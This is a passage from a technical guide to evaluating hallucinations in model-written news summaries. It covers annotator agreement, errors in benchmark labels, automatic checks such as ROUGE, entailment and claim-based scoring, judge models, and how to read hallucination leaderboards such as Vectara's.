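They agree on 90 claims, so $p_o$ is 0.90. The chance that both would say "supported" is 0.86 × 0.84, and the chance that both would say "unsupported" is 0.14 × 0.16. These add up to a $p_e$ of about 0.745, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or about 0.61.

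Correcting for chance agreement matters most when errors are rare. Suppose instead that both annotators accept 90 of 100 claims, and each marks five errors that the other accepts. They still agree on 90% of the claims but on none of the errors, and kappa is −0.05.

Reported agreement percentages can also make annotators seem more consistent than they are. Durmus and colleagues found that 70% to 72% of annotators sided with the majority on summaries in the style of XSum. With five annotators and two possible answers, at least 60% must side with the majority, and annotators who answered by tossing a coin would average about 69%.

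*Fleiss's kappa* extends the idea to more than two annotators. In FRANK, it was 0.58 for whether a sentence contained an error but only 0.39 for the category of error, even though the second figure covers just the sentences that all three workers considered wrong. The majority label still matched an expert's closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 on a small sample. A majority vote can correct one person's mistakes, so the combined labels can be better than any single annotator's.

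Training makes a large difference. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), crowd workers with minimal qualifications had a kappa of 0.07. Two of the researchers labelled a harder set, examples where language models disagreed with the existing label, and had a kappa of 0.49, which rose to 0.85 after they discussed their differences. The kappa from before the discussion is the one to report as agreement, since the later one partly reflects persuasion.

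### Settling disputes

Disagreements between annotators can be settled by discussion or by a vote, and the voting rule can decide the label. In the standard versions of two benchmarks for news summaries, SummEval accepts a summary as consistent only if all three experts gave it the top score, while QAGS-C accepts a sentence if at least two of three annotators judged it consistent. If one annotator objects to a one-sentence summary, it fails under SummEval's rule but passes under QAGS-C's. Maynez and colleagues were more lenient still, counting a hallucination only where all three annotators had marked the same words.

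Sometimes two annotators disagree and both are right. Ding and colleagues cite a summary that says a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports the sentence if 2007 is when the protests happened, but not if it is when the factory moved. They keep both labels and mark the sentence as ambiguous, which they did for fewer than 1% of their sentences.

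### Errors in benchmark labels

Annotators can also agree on a wrong label. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) compared the labels in QAGS-C and SummEval with the judgements of GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A summary counted as disputed if either model disagreed with its label. Two people then reviewed all the disputed summaries in QAGS-C and the first 100 in SummEval. The numbers of changed labels below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

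| Benchmark | Summaries | Disputed | Reviewed | Labels changed | Changed to inconsistent | Changed to consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-C | 235 | 41 | 41 | 22 | 16 | 6 |
| SummEval | 1,600 | 242 | 100 | 78 | 56 | 22 |

Most of the changes were to summaries that the original annotators had passed. In SummEval, passing meant that three experts had each given the summary full marks for consistency.

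The reviewers may have deferred too much to the models, however. They were two of the study's authors, had no earlier experience with this kind of labelling and applied their own definitions of hallucination. They also saw the original label and each model's explanation, and Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations can influence reviewers. If the reviewers couldn't agree, the final label came from a vote among five labels, two of which were the models' own. Nobody reviewed the summaries on which the models and the benchmark agreed, so any errors they shared remain.

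Nahum and colleagues used a stricter method, in which experts judged examples without seeing the original labels or the models' labels. In samples of 160 examples from each of four datasets, between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong. The figure was 16.9% for the summarisation dataset, which uses Maynez and colleagues' annotations. After the labels were corrected, GPT-4 rose from third place to first among nine models, and DeBERTa-v3 dropped from second to eighth.

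Other projects have found similar problems. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) had annotators confirm or reject errors suggested by a model. It found errors in 128 of 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled consistent. Seo and colleagues used language models to choose 344 of 1,749 statements for people to inspect, and found 117 wrong labels and 159 statements whose label was open to dispute. Each inspection took about four minutes, so one person would need about 23 hours for the selected statements and 117 hours for the whole set.

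A newsroom building its own test set can use a model in the same way to find labels to recheck. Reviewers should not see who or what assigned each label. They should also receive some randomly chosen undisputed items, because reviewing only the disputed ones cannot find errors that everyone missed.

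## Checking a text against its source automatically

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers about four dollars to check each machine-written biography of 110 to 155 words. A small model can check 13,000 claims for about 24 cents, but it gets many of them wrong. The simplest automatic checks compare words, names or quotations in the text with those in the source. Others use a language model to judge whether the source supports a sentence.

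### Why ROUGE misses factual errors

Researchers have usually scored summaries with ROUGE. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a summary shares with its reference, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words. If the reference for the warehouse fire is "Three firefighters were hurt in a warehouse fire in Leeds", two possible summaries score as follows:

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Faithful? |
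|---|---|---|---|
| Forty firefighters were hurt in a warehouse fire in Leeds. | 0.90 | 0.89 | No |
| Three fire crew members injured in blaze at Leeds warehouse. | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |

The false summary differs from the reference by one word, and ROUGE gives that word no more weight than any other. The faithful summary scores badly because it uses different wording. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) gives the example of "I am writing my paper in Vancouver". Adding "not" reverses the meaning but leaves nearly all the words the same.

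They also found that ROUGE-2 correlated only weakly with people's judgements of whether summaries agreed with their articles, at 0.18 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.09 on XSum. Comparing a summary with its source instead of a reference doesn't solve the problem. When Durmus and colleagues did this with ROUGE-1, its correlation with faithfulness was 0.12 on CNN/DailyMail, and they found none on XSum.

ROUGE can also reward unsupported additions, as it did when BART guessed details that appeared only in the references.

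### Names, numbers and quotations

*Entity precision* is the share of names, dates and numbers in the output that also appear in the source. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, write it as

$$\text{entity precision}=\frac{N(h\cap s)}{N(h)}$$

Here *N*(*h*) is the number of these items in the output, and *N*(*h* ∩ *s*) is the number that the source also contains. A program such as spaCy finds the items, and a text search looks for each one in the source.

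The warehouse output has four items: "Forty", "Tuesday", "Bradford" and "John Barker". The source contains the first two, so the output scores 2 of 4, or 50%. But in the source, "forty" is the number of staff, not of injured firefighters. Entity precision doesn't detect this error because it checks only whether each item appears in the source, not what the item refers to. Nan and colleagues leave such errors to future work.

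The score also depends on the matching rules. When Nan and colleagues used the method to clean training data, they ignored dates, times and numerals because these vary so much in form. Under that rule the warehouse output scores 0 of 2. A newsroom needs to check numbers, so its program should first convert "forty" and "40" to the same form.

Nan and colleagues also accept a name if the source contains any part of it, so "Barack Obama" matches "Obama". This rule would accept "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", the invented politician in the summary about Zac Goldsmith, because the article contains the surname. They checked ten XSum references by hand and found no errors in the matching, but ten is too few to show how often the rule fails.

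Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, tested a similar check as a detector of unfaithful summaries. They scored it by *balanced accuracy*:

$$\frac12\left(\frac{\text{faithful texts passed}}{\text{all faithful texts}}+\frac{\text{unfaithful texts caught}}{\text{all unfaithful texts}}\right)$$

A detector that passes everything scores 50%, however rare the errors are. The name check scored 56.8%, but it processed 55,900 documents a minute. Its speed makes it useful for finding names that an editor should look up and for inspecting training data. Nan and colleagues found 96.6% of the names in CNN/DailyMail's test references in the source articles, but only 79.3% of those in XSum's.

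Quotations allow a stricter test, because a direct quotation should match its source word for word:

1. Extract every passage between quotation marks.
2. Convert the quotation marks, dashes and spaces in both texts to one form.
3. Search the source for the exact passage.
4. If it is there, compare the speaker named in the output with the speaker in the source.

The first three steps take almost no computing time. They raise false alarms when a writer has translated a quotation or shortened it with an ellipsis. For shortened quotations, the program should search separately for the text on either side of the ellipsis. The fourth step usually needs a person or a language model, and without it a genuine quotation attributed to the wrong speaker would pass. The check also misses reported speech such as "fire chief John Barker said", because it has no quotation marks.

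A model can also copy a quotation without its quotation marks. In one of Min and colleagues' examples, the search assistant Perplexity copied a *Guardian* writer's tribute to the actor Chadwick Boseman from Wikipedia without saying who wrote it. A search for quotation marks would miss this, but a measure of copying would detect it.

### Measuring how much a text copies

Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, define two measures of copying. A program starts at the first word of the output and finds the longest run of words that also occurs in the source. It marks this run as a *fragment* and continues from the next word. If *S* is the output, *F* the set of fragments and |*f*| the number of words in a fragment, then

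$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f\in F}|f|,\qquad \text{density}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f\in F}|f|^2$$

Coverage is the share of the output's words that belong to a copied fragment. Density squares the lengths, so it rises when the fragments are long. These are the results for three texts about the warehouse fire, ignoring capitals and punctuation:

| Text | Words | Fragment lengths | Coverage | Density |
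|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forty staff had already left. | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| A fire at a warehouse in Leeds injured forty staff. | 10 | 8 and 2 | 1.00 | 6.8 |
| The original output | 19 | 3, 2 and six single words | 0.58 | 1.0 |

The second text is false even though every word comes from the source. Grusky and colleagues note that a summary can rearrange an article's words to express something the article doesn't contain. Measures of copying also miss semantic leakage, which Leak-Rate measures, because the prompt's words don't have to reappear in the output.

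Coverage and density are most useful for interpreting other scores, because a model can become more faithful just by copying more. In a study by Durmus and colleagues, 39% of the three-word sequences from a summariser trained on CNN/DailyMail were new, and annotators chose "faithful" 95% of the time. When the same design was trained on XSum, 98% of the sequences were new and annotators chose "faithful" 61% of the time. Anyone who reports a gain in faithfulness should therefore also report density.

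Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, propose a newer measure, the abstraction ratio, to pick out summaries that need a closer look:

$$\text{abstraction ratio}=\frac{(1-c_S)^3}{(1-c_R)^3}$$

Here $c_S$ is the share of the summary's words that also occur in the source, and $c_R$ is the same share for the reference. They consider the risk of hallucination high when the ratio, calculated from pairs of words, is above 2. Of 50 CNN/DailyMail summaries by a version of PEGASUS trained on XSum, 22 were above that level.

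New wording isn't an error, however, and the ratio grows quickly when the reference copies nearly everything from the source. If 10% of a summary's words are new and 5% of the reference's are, the ratio is 8. An editor can use the ratio to decide which summaries to read first, but not to show that they are wrong.

### Entailment checkers

An *entailment checker* takes two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A summary counts as supported only if the checker finds that it follows from the source.

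Early attempts to check summaries this way failed. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained two versions of BERT on existing datasets, one for entailment and one for fact-checking. Both scored about 52% on sentences from news summaries, where guessing would score 50%.

FactCC, an automatic checker, was trained on about a million examples made from news articles. A program took sentences from the articles and kept the meaning of some by leaving them alone or translating them into another language and back. It changed the meaning of others by swapping a name, number or pronoun, or by adding or removing "not". FactCC was trained to judge one sentence against the whole article, and scored 74%.

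The swapped names and numbers came from the same article, so FactCC was trained on errors like "forty" but not on invented names like John Barker. This may explain why Laban and colleagues measured 75.9% on FactCC's own test set but 57.6% on Maynez and colleagues' XSum summaries, where most errors are extrinsic. FactCC was also trained only on CNN/DailyMail articles, so the change of publisher may have contributed. Kryściński and colleagues say that FactCC also misses errors that depend on two summary sentences, such as a "he" that refers to the wrong person.

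Laban and colleagues showed that ordinary entailment models could work if they compared smaller pieces of text. In their example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that an article entailed a three-sentence summary, although the article did not support the third sentence. They then paired each article sentence with each summary sentence and kept the best match for each summary sentence:

$$\text{score}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_i E_{ij}$$

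$E_{ij}$ is the probability that article sentence *i* entails summary sentence *j*, and *N* is the number of summary sentences. The best matches were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. The sentence that scored 0.04 is the faulty one. A ten-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence could still average about 0.9, so an editor should look at the lowest value as well as the average.

The size of the pieces made a large difference to one entailment model but little to another. The figures are balanced accuracies across six datasets of news summaries:

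| Source divided into | Summary divided into | Trained on MNLI | Trained on MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | Whole text | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Paragraphs | Sentences | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| Two-sentence blocks | Sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Sentences | Sentences | 70.3% | 72.1% |
| Sentences | Whole text | 58.7% | 68.4% |

MNLI and VitaminC are both entailment datasets. Splitting the texts into smaller pieces raised the score of the model trained on MNLI by up to 15 points, but the model trained on VitaminC did almost as well on whole texts. Splitting seems to make up for a weakness that better training also reduces. It lowers scores when the source pieces are smaller than the summary pieces, because one source sentence rarely supports a whole summary.

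Checking a claim against one source sentence at a time can also miss support that is spread across sentences. "The Leeds fire began in a store of batteries" is faithful to the warehouse source, but no single sentence there supports it. The first sentence mentions Leeds, and the second has only "it" beginning among the batteries.

Later checkers used larger pieces of the source. AlignScore (Zha, Yang and colleagues, 2023) learned from datasets for seven tasks, including entailment, paraphrase and question answering. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), it divides the source into blocks of about 350 tokens and the output into sentences, keeps the highest block score for each sentence, and averages these scores. The warehouse source fits into one block, but in longer sources AlignScore can miss support for a fact when it is spread over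 two blocks.

*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a checker trained to combine information from different sentences. To make one kind of training example, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported a fact only when read together. For "the fire was in Leeds", these might be "The fire was at the Hill Road depot" and "The Hill Road depot is in Leeds". GPT-4 then wrote one document containing both sentences, which supported the fact, and another with one of them missing, which did not.

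In one example from the paper, a summary of a broadcast discussion said that airlines blamed weather and labour problems, "but experts disagree". The expert in the transcript disagreed about labour but accepted that airlines can't control the weather. To reject the summary, a checker has to detect that the sentence makes two claims about the expert and that only the one about labour is true.

The best MiniCheck model checks a sentence against a whole document, as FactCC did. The researchers also tried splitting each sentence into atomic claims first, but this did not consistently improve accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy rose by 0.3 points while its cost doubled, AlignScore's rose by 1.1 points, and the best MiniCheck model's fell by 1.4 points. Splitting does, however, show an editor which part of a sentence failed.

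### Question-based checks

Another approach turns the summary into questions and looks for the answers in the source. In FEQA, by Durmus and colleagues, a program hides a name or noun phrase in a summary sentence, and BART writes a question whose answer is the hidden words. A second model answers the question from the source alone. QAGS, by Wang and colleagues, answers each question once from the summary and once from the source, and normally uses 20 questions per summary.

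Both methods compare the two answers by F1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. The warehouse output might produce these questions:

| Question | Output | Source | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many firefighters were hurt? | Forty | Three | 0 |
| Where was the warehouse? | Bradford | Leeds | 0 |
| Who described the fire? | John Barker | The fire service | 0 |
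| When was the fire? | Tuesday | Tuesday night | 0.67 |

The average is 0.17. The questions reveal all three errors and give an editor the source's version beside the output's. But "Tuesday" loses a third of a point even though it is faithful, because F1 compares words instead of meanings. Durmus and colleagues found this kind of problem in 16 of the 100 question-and-answer pairs they examined. The question-answering model behaved correctly in 78 of the 100.

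A question can also contain the error it is meant to find. If a summary says the fire killed three firefighters, the question might be "How many firefighters did the fire kill?" A model could answer "three" even though the source says the fire injured three, and the check would miss the error. Errors in verbs are therefore harder to catch than errors in names or numbers.

QAGS correlated with people's judgements at 0.55 on CNN/DailyMail, about three times the figure for ROUGE-2, but at only 0.17 on XSum. For XSum, Wang and colleagues had put the journalist's introductory sentence back into the article so that names missing without it would not confuse people or QAGS. With five questions instead of 20, the correlation on CNN/DailyMail fell to 0.42.

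FEQA, a question-based check, easily beat an entailment model in Durmus and colleagues' tests, but that model had to compare each summary sentence with the whole source. When Laban and colleagues later split the texts into smaller units, entailment did better than question-based checks. They were also much slower, processing 20 to 40 documents a minute, while the entailment method SummaC processed more than 400. Question-based checks are best kept for drafts that another check has already flagged, where an editor can compare the answers drawn from the summary and the source.

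### Claim-based checks

A claim-based check automates the method that annotators use. A model divides the output into atomic claims, and a second step checks each one. For an output *y* with a list of claims $A_y$ and a source *C*, Min and colleagues' score is

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[a\text{ is supported by }C]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 otherwise. A model's *FActScore* is the average over the responses in which it answered.

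Min and colleagues checked model-written biographies against Wikipedia. People did the checking first, and the share of claims supported was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity, all in their 2023 versions. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, which a single verdict per sentence would hide. An automatic version then estimated these scores to within two percentage points, so it can rank models, but it may misjudge many individual claims because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

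The score assumes that every claim is clearly either supported or unsupported, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, keeps the same two steps and makes the same assumptions. Weighting all claims equally suits news poorly, because a wrong casualty count matters more than a wrong day of the week. The score also doesn't penalize omissions, so a model can improve it by writing only what is easy to support.

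To check a news draft, a newsroom can replace Wikipedia with the reporter's source material and use an entailment checker for the second step. The checker needs all of that material. Of 30 sampled claims that Min and colleagues' annotators had marked as unsupported, three were mislabeled, typically because the information wasn't on the subject's own Wikipedia page.

Bad splitting can cause errors of its own:

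- The split can remove a false link. "Staff left because three firefighters were injured" might become "Staff left" and "Three firefighters were injured". The source supports both claims, but not the "because".
- The split can remove the context that a claim needs to make sense by itself. The *MiniCheck* researchers had GPT-4 rewrite sentences to stand alone, which changed between 11% and 57% of them depending on the dataset. Accuracy did not improve, perhaps because the models could often guess the missing context.
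- One invention can produce several unsupported claims. About 14% of InstructGPT's claims received the label "irrelevant", mostly because they depended on an earlier claim that was unsupported. FActScore counts these against the model too.
- The model that does the splitting can fail. Agrawal (2025), in *Graphing the Truth*, had a model turn both source and summary into triples of subject, verb and object, and treated every failed extraction as a hallucination. This method scored 53% on SummEval, barely above chance. Checking whole sentences scored 67%, or 70% when the checker also saw the neighbouring sentences.

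An engineer can catch some of these problems by joining the claims back together and comparing the result with the original sentence. If a reason, date or speaker is missing, the split is not safe to use.

### Benchmark results

The two largest comparisons of these checks are SummaC, from 2021, and LLM-AggreFact, which *MiniCheck* introduced in 2024 and which combines ten datasets. All accuracy figures are balanced accuracies. SummaC is also the name of a check. Its basic version keeps only the best match for each sentence, while its trained version learns from the full distribution of scores.

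| Check | SummaC, 2021 | Documents per minute | LLM-AggreFact, 2024 | Cost of 13,000 checks, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name overlap | 56.8% | 55,900 | – | – |
| FEQA | 58.7% | 34 | – | – |
| FactCC | 62.8% | 13,900 | – | – |
| QuestEval (questions) | 69.4% | 23 | – | – |
| QAFactEval (questions) | – | – | 66.5% | 1.87 |
| SummaC, basic | 72.1% | 435 | 67.9% | 0.85 |
| SummaC, trained | 74.4% | 433 | 62.1% | 0.85 |
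| AlignScore | – | – | 70.4% | 0.20 |
| MiniCheck, best model | – | – | 74.7% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 75.3% | 107 |

The trained version of SummaC did best in 2021 but scored below the basic version in 2024. The two benchmarks contain different texts and set the pass mark differently. Laban and colleagues tuned the pass mark for each dataset in 2021, while the 2024 comparison always used the midpoint of the scale. A newsroom that adopts a checker should therefore test it on the newsroom's own texts and set its own pass mark.

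Average scores also hide weaker results on individual datasets. On the CNN/DailyMail summaries in LLM-AggreFact, MiniCheck scored 69.9% and AlignScore only 52.4%. Zha and colleagues had reported that AlignScore matched or beat checks based on ChatGPT and GPT-4, but GPT-4 scored about five points higher than AlignScore in the 2024 comparison.

More recent figures give no sign that small checkers have solved the problem. In 2025, Agrawal reported a best result of 70% on SummEval, compared with 66% for HHEM, another small checker, and 71.5% for GraphEval, an earlier method based on triples. SummEval's labels contain many errors, so gaps of a few points mean little. The 2026 comparison of human and model summaries also relied on claim-based checks. The near-tie between MiniCheck and GPT-4 dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence about today's general-purpose models prompted as judges.

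When errors are rare, most of the flags from a checker with 75% balanced accuracy can be wrong. Suppose it correctly classifies 75% of supported sentences and 75% of unsupported ones, and 100 sentences in 1,000 are unsupported. It catches 75 of the 100 but also flags 225 of the 900 supported sentences, so three out of four flags are false alarms. A checker like this can help an editor decide where to look first, but it shouldn't approve or reject a story by itself.

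### Which check catches which error

Each check should give the following results on the warehouse sentence if its parts work as intended:

| Check | "Forty" | "Bradford" | "John Barker" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | No; it gives only an overall score | No | No |
| Entity precision | No; the number is in the source | Yes | Yes |
| Quotation matching | No | No | No; the sentence has no quotation marks |
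| Coverage and density | No; it counts as a copied word | Only as a new word, like "hurt" | Only as new words |
| Entailment checker on the whole sentence | Flags the sentence, but not the word | Flags the sentence, but not the word | Flags the sentence, but not the name |
| Question-based check | Yes, if a question asks how many | Yes, if a question asks where | Yes, if a question asks who |
| Claim-based check | Yes, if the number stays with "firefighters" | Yes | Yes |

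## Testing a judge model and reading a hallucination rate

A *judge model* is a general-purpose language model that is given a source and a text and instructed to judge whether the source supports the text. It does the same job as an entailment checker but without special training for it. A published hallucination rate usually comes from a judge or a checker, so it reflects that model's mistakes as well as those of the model being tested.

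### Prompting and testing a judge

The simplest prompt for the warehouse fire contains the source, the sentence about John Barker, and the question of whether the source supports everything in the sentence. The judge has to answer "yes" or "no" so that a program can count the answers. Longer prompts include instructions to explain the reasoning before answering, go through the text sentence by sentence, or check a list of atomic claims. These prompts are all *zero-shot*, meaning they contain no worked examples. A prompt should also state whether the judge may accept true details that are not in the source.

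To test a judge, researchers run it on texts that people have already labelled and calculate two figures. *Sensitivity* is the share of texts with errors that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of faithful texts that it passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, so very different judges can get the same score. A judge with 95% sensitivity and 55% specificity scores 75%, as does one with the figures reversed, but the first wrongly flags 45% of faithful texts and the second misses 45% of texts with errors. Mistakes in the human labels also limit how well any judge can score.

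### Hard cases in FaithBench

*FaithBench* tests judges and other detectors on summaries that are hard to classify. Much of the work came from Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations. The researchers took summaries by ten models released in 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3.1. They ran five detectors on the summaries and kept passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten. After they removed unsuitable passages, 750 summaries of 75 passages remained.

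Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in the field, marked the suspect words in each summary and chose one of three labels:

- *Unwanted* hallucinations contradict the passage, or add something that is neither supported nor true.
- *Benign* ones add something that the passage lacks but that general knowledge or common sense supports, so a reader would accept it.
- *Questionable* ones are cases in which people may disagree about whether there is a hallucination at all.

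The annotators agreed fairly well on which summaries were consistent and which contained unwanted hallucinations, with a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.749. The score fell to 0.582 when "questionable" was a separate category. Before the annotators discussed their differences, agreement had been as low as zero in some cases.

The main test counted questionable summaries as hallucinated and benign ones as acceptable. The best detector, which used GPT-4o to check a list of claims, had a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. Asking GPT-4o a simple question about the whole summary scored 56.2%. Most of the other detectors scored close to 50%, and their main error was passing summaries with unwanted hallucinations.

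These scores are low partly because the researchers chose summaries that detectors disagreed about, and when two detectors disagree, one of them must be wrong. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 80% to 85% with whole-summary prompts on two datasets that were not chosen this way.

For the same reason, *FaithBench* doesn't measure a model's normal error rate. In this difficult set, 40% of GPT-4o's summaries contained an unwanted hallucination. The benchmark is more useful for showing how much a ranking depends on the definition of hallucination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third place on unwanted hallucinations but fell to seventh when questionable and benign ones also counted, because it added a lot of correct background.

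### Showing the judge labelled examples

Tamber and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *FaithBench*, built a judge called FaithJudge. Its prompt includes other models' summaries of the same article, along with the words annotators marked, the related article passages and the labels. They tested it by showing it nine of an article's ten summaries with their labels and asking it to judge the tenth.

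This test excludes the benign and questionable summaries, so its scores are not directly comparable with the original scores. The table gives balanced accuracy for two OpenAI models with four prompts. RAGTruth is a dataset of labelled answers and summaries generated by models from 2023 and earlier.

| Prompt | GPT-4o, FaithBench | o3-mini, FaithBench | GPT-4o, RAGTruth summaries | o3-mini, RAGTruth summaries |
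|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a list of claims | 65.3% | 67.4% | 75.7% | 74.6% |
| Reason about the whole summary | 62.5% | 63.3% | 85.1% | 83.2% |
| FACTS Grounding's prompt | 65.9% | 68.8% | 82.6% | 79.8% |
| FaithJudge | 79.5% | 84.0% | – | – |

No zero-shot prompt was best on both datasets, so a newsroom should try several on its own texts. The labelled examples raised o3-mini's score on *FaithBench* by 15 points over its best zero-shot prompt. In a separate comparison on parts of RAGTruth, they added about 4 to 10 points.

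With FaithJudge's prompt, o3-mini flagged 322 of the 396 summaries that contained unwanted hallucinations, a sensitivity of 81%. It passed 176 of the 203 consistent summaries, a specificity of 87%. Sensitivity rose as the prompt included more examples, while specificity fell slightly.

Examples probably help because models often make mistakes at the same places in an article, though Tamber and colleagues did not test this. FaithJudge works only for articles whose summaries people have already annotated, so it can't check a new story on deadline. But a newsroom could annotate several summaries of each of 50 old stories and then use FaithJudge to compare new models on those stories.

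Different judges can also give very different rates for the same texts. When three models judged the same 511 responses by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini itself flagged 31 (6%), o3-mini flagged 52 (10%) and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick flagged 71 (14%). All three judges still ranked Llama last among the three models, and they disagreed only about first place, which Gemini gave to o3-mini. Rankings from a judge may therefore be more reliable than the rates, at least when the gaps are large.

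### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

Even a fairly good judge gives a misleading rate when errors are rare. Suppose that 3% of a model's texts contain an error, and that the judge has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. These are the expected results for 10,000 texts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an error | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Faithful | 485 | 9,215 | 9,700 |
| Total | 725 | 9,275 | 10,000 |

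The judge flags 7.25% of the texts, more than twice the true rate, and two thirds of the flags are false. If *p* is the true rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share flagged is

$$f=ps+(1-p)(1-c)$$

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

$$p=\frac{f+c-1}{s+c-1}=\frac{0.0725+0.95-1}{0.80+0.95-1}=\frac{0.0225}{0.75}=0.03$$

The correction recovers the rate, but it doesn't identify which of the 725 flags are false.

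Correcting the rate also requires an accurate specificity. If the 95% came from 200 labelled faithful texts, the true figure could easily be three points higher or lower. At 98% the corrected rate would be 6.7%, and at 92% it would be below zero. With about 1,800 labelled faithful texts, the uncertainty shrinks to about one point either way, but the corrected rate still ranges from 1.7% to 4.3%.

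False alarms also make models look more alike. The same judge would flag 5.75% of the texts from a model with a true rate of 1%, so a threefold difference between two models would appear as 5.75% against 7.25%. The calculation assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both models' texts. If the judge often wrongly flags texts because of one model's style, that model's rate will be too high even after the correction.

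### The Vectara leaderboard

Vectara has published a table of hallucination rates for language models since 2023. Each model summarises the same articles, and Vectara's Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), a trained detector rather than a prompted judge, scores each summary from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. The score doesn't distinguish a wrong casualty figure from a harmless addition.

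The original test set for Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* had about 1,000 articles, with a median length of about 217 words. In the August 2025 edition, the leading models had hallucination rates between 0.6% and 1.3%. That is a difference of about seven articles, too few to rank the models with any confidence.

Vectara replaced the test in late 2025. The new set has over 7,700 articles, which are not public, so developers can't train on them and outsiders can't check HHEM's verdicts. The articles are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover fields such as law, medicine, finance and sport. Vectara considers about half of them complex, including a technical manual for an electronic device. In the new prompt, Vectara tells models to use only the passage, not to infer anything, and to keep the summary to no more than 20% of the passage's length.

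In the table published at launch, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a larger and newer model, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Vectara adds new models to its leaderboard, so the current table is a better guide for choosing a model now.

Vectara changed the articles and the prompt together, so the new rates can't be compared with the old ones, and the higher figures don't mean that models became less faithful in 2025. Vectara also found more hallucinations in summaries of long or complex articles, so a newsroom that summarises short reports may see lower rates than those in the table.

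Refusals also affect the table, because Vectara calculates the hallucination rate only from articles that a model agrees to summarise. It reports the *answer rate* separately. The top 25 includes only models that answered at least 95% of the time, but these models could still refuse up to 5% of the articles. If a model refused the hardest ones, its hallucination rate would look better than it should.

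HHEM's accuracy is harder to judge. Vectara reports in *HHEM 2.1* that this version detects hallucinations better than GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Tamber and colleagues found that the free version averaged 65.8% balanced accuracy on whole summaries across four datasets, while the newer GPT-4o averaged 77.4% with its better prompt. The leaderboard uses the commercial version, which scored about three points higher than the free one on *FaithBench*.

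The launch article gives no sensitivity or specificity for HHEM on the new set, so a reader can't correct Flash-Lite's 3.3% for HHEM's mistakes. The score does limit how many false alarms HHEM could have raised. If HHEM wrongly flagged 5% of faithful summaries, Flash-Lite would have scored about 5% even with no errors. The score doesn't limit how many errors HHEM could have missed. If HHEM raised no false alarms but caught only 40% of the errors, the true rate would be 3.3/0.4, or about 8%.

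### Why longer texts score worse

Most leaderboards count a text as wrong if it contains at least one error. Suppose that each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in *n* claims is

$$1-(1-0.01)^n$$

This gives 4.9% for five claims and 9.6% for ten. A model that writes ten claims will seem nearly twice as unreliable as one that writes five, even though its claims are just as accurate.

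A judge's false alarms also add up across claims. If the judge checks claims one at a time and wrongly flags 1% of the supported ones, it will flag 9.6% of faithful texts with ten claims.

Vectara's 20% limit prevents very long summaries, but for a 500-word article, one model can still write 30 words and another 100. Vectara also reports each model's average summary length, which readers should check before comparing two models' hallucination rates. A fairer test would ask every model for the same number of words, or report errors per claim as well as per text.

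Tamber and colleagues point out that a model could avoid hallucinations altogether by copying the article, so a low hallucination rate should also be read alongside a measure of copying, such as density.

### Why reasoning models score badly

Many of the models with high rates on the new leaderboard are reasoning models. The pattern had already appeared on the old leaderboard. Early in 2025, Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* compared four reasoning models with similar models that answer directly:

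| Reasoning model | Rate | Similar model without reasoning | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 16.1% | Qwen2.5-32B | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% |
| o1 | 2.4% | GPT-4o | 1.5% |
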